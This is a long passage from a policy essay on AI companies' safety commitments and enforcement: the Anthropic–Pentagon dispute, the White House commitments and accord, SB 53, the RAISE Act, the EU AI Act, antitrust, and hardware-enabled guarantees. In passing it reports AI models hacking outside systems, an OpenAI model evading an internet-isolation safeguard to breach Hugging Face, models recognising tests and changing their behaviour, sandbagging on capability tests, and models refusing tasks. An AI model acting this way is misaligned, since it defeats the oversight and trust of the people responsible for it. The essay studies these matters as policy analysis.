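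Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, however, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's findings do not fully resolve this concern, because a model's training could lead it to refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic interfering. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the military used a separate version and tested each new model before using it, and other companies' models can also refuse or fail. The majority's concern is a better reason to test every supplier's models than to blacklist one supplier.

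The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product. She wrote that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

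Anthropic might not regain the Pentagon's business even if it wins. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and officials expected to move the rest by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers. Other parts of the government have been less wary, and Lin cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

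### Whether a supplier may set limits

The department argues that voters can hold a government responsible for how it fights but cannot hold a supplier responsible. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, made the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

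Michael gave the court the example of a meeting in December 2025, at which he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. This would have made the bans more flexible, but a commander cannot sensibly let an urgent decision depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department switch to another supplier. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a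 detailed picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic's first argument is stronger, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customer how a product fails. The second is a political judgement that the existing law is too weak. A company has no special authority to make that judgement for the country, but it needs none to decline a sale. Talk of a veto also overstates Anthropic's power, since the company could not have detected a forbidden use, let alone stopped one.

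The department had a good case for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The government also had a narrower way to address the fear of interference. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on.

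### Why Google gave way and Anthropic did not

Two cases cannot show why Google dropped its promise and Anthropic has so far kept its own, because the companies differed in almost every way that might matter. Google also kept its promise for more than six years, while Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, and Anthropic may yet drop them. The comparison can still show that some explanations are too simple.

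Narrow wording probably helped. Anthropic was defending two specific bans, and giving up its other restrictions had made those two easier to keep. But the wording was narrow partly because Anthropic had already conceded in negotiations whatever it cared about least. The bans were also hard to check. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, and the public could not normally read the contracts. Biddle's employer, The Intercept, had to sue to get them.

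Anthropic's restrictions were in a contract, so it could not give way without signing something new, while Google could edit its web page by itself. The contract made only a modest difference, because the restrictions bound the department, and the department wanted them removed. If Anthropic had agreed, it is hard to see who could have sued.

Public attention made it harder for Anthropic to retreat, because after Amodei's statement people would have noticed if the company had signed. Google, by contrast, could remove its list in an ordinary update, long after the protests of 2018. But attention also made holding out more damaging for Anthropic, if Lin is right that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Anthropic also drew some of that attention itself by publishing its refusal, so publicity cannot be the whole reason it refused.

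Google employees won the company's promise in 2018 but did not prevent its removal. At Anthropic, the evidence of employees' influence is indirect. The company told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its leaders may therefore have expected many employees to object, perhaps even to leave, but the company kept the limits, so this was not tested. A group of employees from rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

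Amodei's convictions probably explain part of why Anthropic kept this promise. In January, weeks before the ultimatum, he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Yet he began his February statement by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies, which is close to the reason Google gave for removing its list. The same leadership had also just dropped the promise to pause, so a general commitment to safety doesn't explain why Anthropic kept this one. Amodei may have felt more strongly about it, but much of the evidence for that is that he kept it.

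Anthropic, however, stood to lose far more money by keeping its promise than Google did. A contract worth up to $200 million was small for Google and alone is unlikely to have led the company to change its principles, though Google may have hoped for much more military work. Hegseth's threat raised Anthropic's gain from breaking its promise, the *G* of the enforcement condition, from the value of one contract to the value of all the business the government could take away. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

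The company may not have expected to lose that much. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published the day after the letter arrived, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers and that the company would challenge it in court. He was discussing only the letter, which was much narrower than the bans Trump and Hegseth had announced online. He was also trying to reassure customers, whereas in court Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress its potential losses.

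## Promises to governments and the laws that followed

The US government tried to make Anthropic give up its limits in their dispute, but at other times it has asked AI companies to accept limits. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

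### Eight promises to the White House

The companies made eight promises:

1. To test models for serious dangers before release, with outsiders as well as staff.
2. To share information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.
4. To reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. To help people recognize AI-generated sound and images.
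6. To publish what their models can and cannot do.
7. To study the risks AI poses to society.
8. To apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had therefore promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which was stricter for weaker developers.

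Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration described the commitments as a first step and an "important bridge to government action" (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The companies meant to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. Biden followed with an executive order on AI in October 2023. His successor rescinded the order, but the commitments remained in place.

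### What the companies disclosed

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 answers. Two researchers independently searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their two co-authors.

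The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The other nine scored between 37% and 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The abstract gives the average as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. This promise had three questions, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. None of the five companies that scored got all three points, so together they earned at most ten, or 20.8%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and if Google and Amazon got one each, the total is eight points, or 17%.

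Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many received those points because they produced neither. The eight companies that did produce them averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure, so OpenAI's 83% does not mean that it kept five sixths of its promises. A score can understate how well a company behaved, because apart from the sixth promise, on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. A company might protect its weights very well and not say how, to avoid helping thieves. A score can also overstate how well a company behaved, because a company could earn a point for a worthwhile step even if it also did something that undermined it. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it disbanded its superalignment team in 2024.

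It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than a year to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the promises better. If so, some high scorers had promised to do what they were already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future agreement should publish a report six months later on what they did about each promise. Such reports would take little effort and would make a company's silence about a promise easier to interpret.

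### The Seoul commitments

Companies made a bolder promise in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

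The largest American developers mostly met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs by the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft, missed its own date for finishing it, and published a full version in August 2025. Other signatories, such as Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China, seem to have published nothing comparable in time. Williams and Freund counted only twelve such frameworks in the whole industry in 2026. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore probably still not kept even this part of the promise, and no one penalized them.

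The promise to stop is harder to assess, because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. In July 2026, Anthropic's website still listed the Seoul commitments among those the company was "meeting and working towards", five months after it had given up its general promise to pause. The two positions may be consistent, since Anthropic's new policy still provides for delay in some situations. But Anthropic would decide whether they are, because the governments in Seoul created no body to determine whether a company had broken its commitments.

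### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. That summer, AI models had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

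Under the accord, developers should have four layers of control. They should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that any problems are fixed.

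This is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments, but much of it was not new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signing companies already followed several of the practices, and that existing safeguards had not always worked. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, were not among the six signatories.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato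 Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Wheeler's objection is serious, because a company that chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may examine can make the audit as weak as it likes. METR's light October review of Anthropic and its deeper November review would presumably both count as outside audits under the accord.

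The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
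| End of 2026 | Say how and by when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Have basic internal rules for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | "Aim" to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is complying |

These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, since outsiders can check whether it has named an auditor by New Year. Outsiders can learn little about quality from the dates, though, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House describes the board review only as an aim, in wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company could postpone the review without breaking its promise.

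A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which in principle could include a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The government could also punish a company informally, and it showed in February how severe it could be when it punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models. Emil Michael, who signed the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, is now a vice chair of the task force. Companies might well take that into account, but they cannot be sure that the government would be as severe about a missing safety audit. Informal penalties also depend on which companies the president likes, so they are a poor way to enforce a common standard.

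### What California's law adds

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

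A developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the state's attorney general can sue for. The same fines apply to failing to publish a framework, failing to report a serious incident, or making a false statement that the law forbids.

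The law also makes it easier to learn that something has gone wrong. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Employers must not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks. A researcher at OpenAI who learned of such a risk in 2023 had much less protection, and could lose a fortune by speaking out after leaving.

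The fines are small. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. If following its framework would delay a new model and cost a company $100 million, a single fine would be far too small to deter it from breaking the framework, even if it were certain to be caught. Enforcement would matter only if a court counted a great many violations, or if the lawsuit did more damage than the fine by exposing internal documents and frightening customers or investors.

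The company can also rewrite its framework without the state's approval. Sánchez-Cuenca found the same weakness in promises to follow a rule that come without a promise to keep the rule in place. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would have easily met the publication requirement, since the company published the new policy at once and explained its reasons at length.

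The test did not apply, because Anthropic keeps two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. The RSP remains a voluntary policy, which Anthropic says may go beyond or differ from what regulations require. The compliance framework is broader in one respect, since it still covers radiological and nuclear threats, which Anthropic removed from the RSP in February. But a company with two documents can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the law's penalty for breaking a framework does not apply. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply to both, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

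SB 53 turns a promise into a legal duty for as long as the company chooses to keep making it. This is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because a company that wants to depart from its framework must now change it in public first.

### California sues OpenAI

One of OpenAI's models got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena the same week it signed the White House accord, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

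In November Bonta sued OpenAI, a year after signing a memorandum with the company on its restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

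California's lawsuit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Both are much older grounds for a lawsuit than SB 53. They may also be more threatening to a company of OpenAI's size, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to change its conduct as well as to pay.

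Private citizens are suing too. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach that relies on a state law against computer fraud. The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying that its model acted autonomously. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, but a victim of a specific break-in has a recent and identifiable injury, which Musk lacked when he sued over OpenAI's founding mission.

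### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot yet enforce it.

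Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

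| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
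| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Who judges a rewritten framework | The company | The company | The company at first, but the Commission can find it inadequate |

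The bottom row is probably the most important. A developer that signed the code must give the Commission its framework and any update. If the developer weakened its framework and followed the weaker version, it could still breach the act, because the duty to reduce serious risks comes from the law, which the developer cannot amend. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market.

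The possible fines are also much larger. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined 3% of that, or €600 million. Such a fine could change a company's decision about releasing a model if it thought the Commission was likely to impose it. But the Commission has had this power for only four months, and regulators who want Europe to catch up in AI may be reluctant to use it against the companies whose models European businesses depend on.

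Governments can rewrite laws too. Members of the US Congress have tried to override state AI rules, and a federal law that did so could cancel both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Still, a company has to persuade a legislature to change a law, while it needs only its own board's approval to drop a voluntary policy.

All three regimes also depend heavily on companies' own evidence about their models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure works well for simple systems, whose secrets are mostly commercial, but less well for models that can recognize a test and change their behaviour. A developer might then publish honest results that mislead everyone, including itself. Rost compared only six cases and rated them alone, so the general pattern is tentative. But the problem of models recognizing tests is real, and requiring companies to publish their test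 results does not solve it.

### An agreement among rivals

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that its rivals would carry on. If all the companies promised to slow down together, this reason would be much weaker. Each company would also have a strong interest in watching the others, and companies can do this better than the public or most governments.

However, such an agreement creates a new temptation, because a company that secretly continues while its rivals wait could gain a long lead. Suppose that lead is worth 30, and the company would lose 50 if the others caught it. By the enforcement condition, it will keep the agreement only if the chance of being caught is above 60%. If rivals cannot inspect one another's data centres, the chance may be lower than that.

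In the United States, competition law is a further obstacle. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is usually illegal, even if they have good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

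On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The claim looks weak if those statements are the only evidence, since American courts generally want proof of an actual agreement, and executives may say similar things in public without having made one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even open discussion of a joint pause.

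Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because the need for a waiver depends on what the companies want to agree on. Sharing methods for testing models, or warnings about a new kind of failure, raises few legal problems. Agreeing on when to stop training is much riskier legally. The White House accord carries less legal risk because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but not to limit their pace.

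Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be wary of an exemption, because the few companies that lead the field could use safety talks to keep out smaller competitors or keep prices high, and customers would find it hard to tell. Guidance is safer for the public but does less for the companies, because it would not stop private customers from suing. A law that required every developer to slow down under the same conditions would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement.

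A waiver would also leave out Chinese developers, whose best models are only months behind. An American agreement could still gain some time, but the companies would have to decide how much of their lead they were willing to give up.

### Chips that could hold their owners to a rule

No political rule can remove an option as completely as Cortés did by sinking his boats. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed building rules into the chips that train and run AI models, which would come closer to that. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

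In the proposed design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt and sign them, then produce statements that outsiders can check. For instance, the owner of many such chips could use them together to certify that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. This could let rivals verify a joint pause without opening their data centres to one another.

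The processor could also enforce a rule by stopping a training run that exceeded an agreed size or whose model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign believable statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Whether the owner could escape the rule depends on who is allowed to change it. Petrie and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from the owner alone to a group of states that must jointly approve any change. If the owner alone could change the rule, like any company policy, the chip would only prove what the owner was doing. If the states had to approve changes, the owner would have given up the power to revoke the rule. The device could also require a software update about every three months and stop working without one. Governments could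 then correct a bad rule, but whoever controlled the updates could also switch off a country's AI chips, so states would want to be very sure about that group before buying any.

Nobody had built such a device when Petrie and colleagues published the proposal. They were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The enclosure would have to withstand a government that had physical possession of the chip and years to try to break in. Every side would also have to trust the factories. Encrypted computing already existed on single chips, but Nvidia's products did not yet extend it to the large groups of chips that train advanced models. Petrie and colleagues also hoped that US export rules would encourage demand for secure chips, but the Trump administration cancelled those rules the month after they published the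 proposal.

Some difficulties would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly. A rule based on a dangerous-capability test is only as good as the test, and Petrie and colleagues describe stopping developers from training models to underperform on such tests deliberately as a very difficult open problem. Limits on computation are easier to verify, but they become less restrictive as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years.

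The owner would also have other chips. Suppose a company puts the new devices in four fifths of its data centres and keeps ordinary chips in the rest. A training run that takes three months on all of them would take about fifteen on the ordinary ones alone. The rule would only slow the company down until it bought more unrestricted chips. For the commitment to hold, somebody would have to track nearly all the world's advanced chips, and the companies and states with the most chips would have to agree to that before any of them was bound.
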